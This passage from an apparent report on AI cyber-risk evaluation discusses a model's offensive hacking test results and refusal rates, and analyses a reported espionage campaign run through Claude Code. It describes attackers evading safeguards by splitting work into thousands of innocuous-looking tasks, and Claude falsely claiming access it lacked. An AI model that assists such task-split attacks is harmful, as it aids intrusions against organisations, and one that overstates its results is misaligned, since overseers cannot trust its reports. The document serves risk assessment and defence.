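The most direct evidence came from tests on real software, in which OpenAI had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised but gave no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

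These results do not clearly meet the wording of the threshold, which requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or new kinds of attack from start to finish. Two successes on two targets would be compatible with a success rate as low as 16% on similar ones. In Irregular's tests, Astra also successfully attacked phones, browsers and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may not mean the same thing by "hardened". The rating still seems reasonable, since waiting for proof of working attacks on many critical systems would have meant training and using the model without the extra precautions.

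A Critical rating describes what a model can do, but the risk also depends on the safeguards that follow. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking requests designed to get around refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra, the more capable model, may therefore be harder to misuse, at least for attackers who rely on tricks like those in the test.

Murray and colleagues object that thresholds of this kind never measure risk, so a company can't tell how much its safeguards reduce risk or whether they are sufficient. The criticism is fair, but a threshold can trigger precautions before anyone agrees on the probabilities. Companies also have to consider benefits to defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Astra's ability to find unknown flaws helps an attacker who finds them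 first and a software maker who fixes them first, and its whole-chain success rate is the same in both cases.

### An espionage campaign as an outside check

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to run much of a spying campaign. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes how the campaign worked. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. People chose the objectives and set rough limits. Software built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then did the reconnaissance, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and collected data.

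The group got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into thousands of small tasks that looked like ordinary security work. The group mostly used familiar, freely available hacking tools. Claude often exaggerated its success, for example by claiming access it didn't have, so people had to check whether stolen passwords worked and which findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign down.

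The case confirms that the third threat model, in which a capable group supplies the judgement that an agent lacks, is realistic. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved none of the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. The models were different, so this isn't a direct comparison. But a developer would have been seriously mistaken to treat a zero on such a test as proof that a model would be useless in a real operation.

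The campaign also bears on the forecasting methods. Earlier in 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues had judged that AI mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks, which fits a campaign that combined ordinary tools with extensive automation. Murray and colleagues had modeled espionage by the most capable states and estimated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce expected harm, partly because unreliable tools would hinder attackers. Claude's false claims were that kind of hindrance, yet the group kept using it against about 30 targets. This counts somewhat against the estimate, which Murray and colleagues attributed partly to a flaw in how the AI had expressed its uncertainty. It doesn't refute the estimate, because one group's choice can't show whether total harm went up or down.

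A single campaign can't validate a success rate either. If a group broke into 3 of 30 targets, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 2% to 27%, and that rate would combine easy and hard targets, and single and repeated attempts. The public also hears only about detected campaigns. Finally, the case doesn't show what the same group would have achieved without Claude, which we would need to know to judge how much risk the model added.

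It would be much more informative to know how many targets the group got through at each stage and how often a person stepped in. Evaluators could compare those figures with stage-by-stage results from a cyber range to see where the test was too easy or too hard. AI companies have some of the necessary records, but Irregular warns that attackers can spread their work over several companies' models, which would leave each company with records of only part of the chain.
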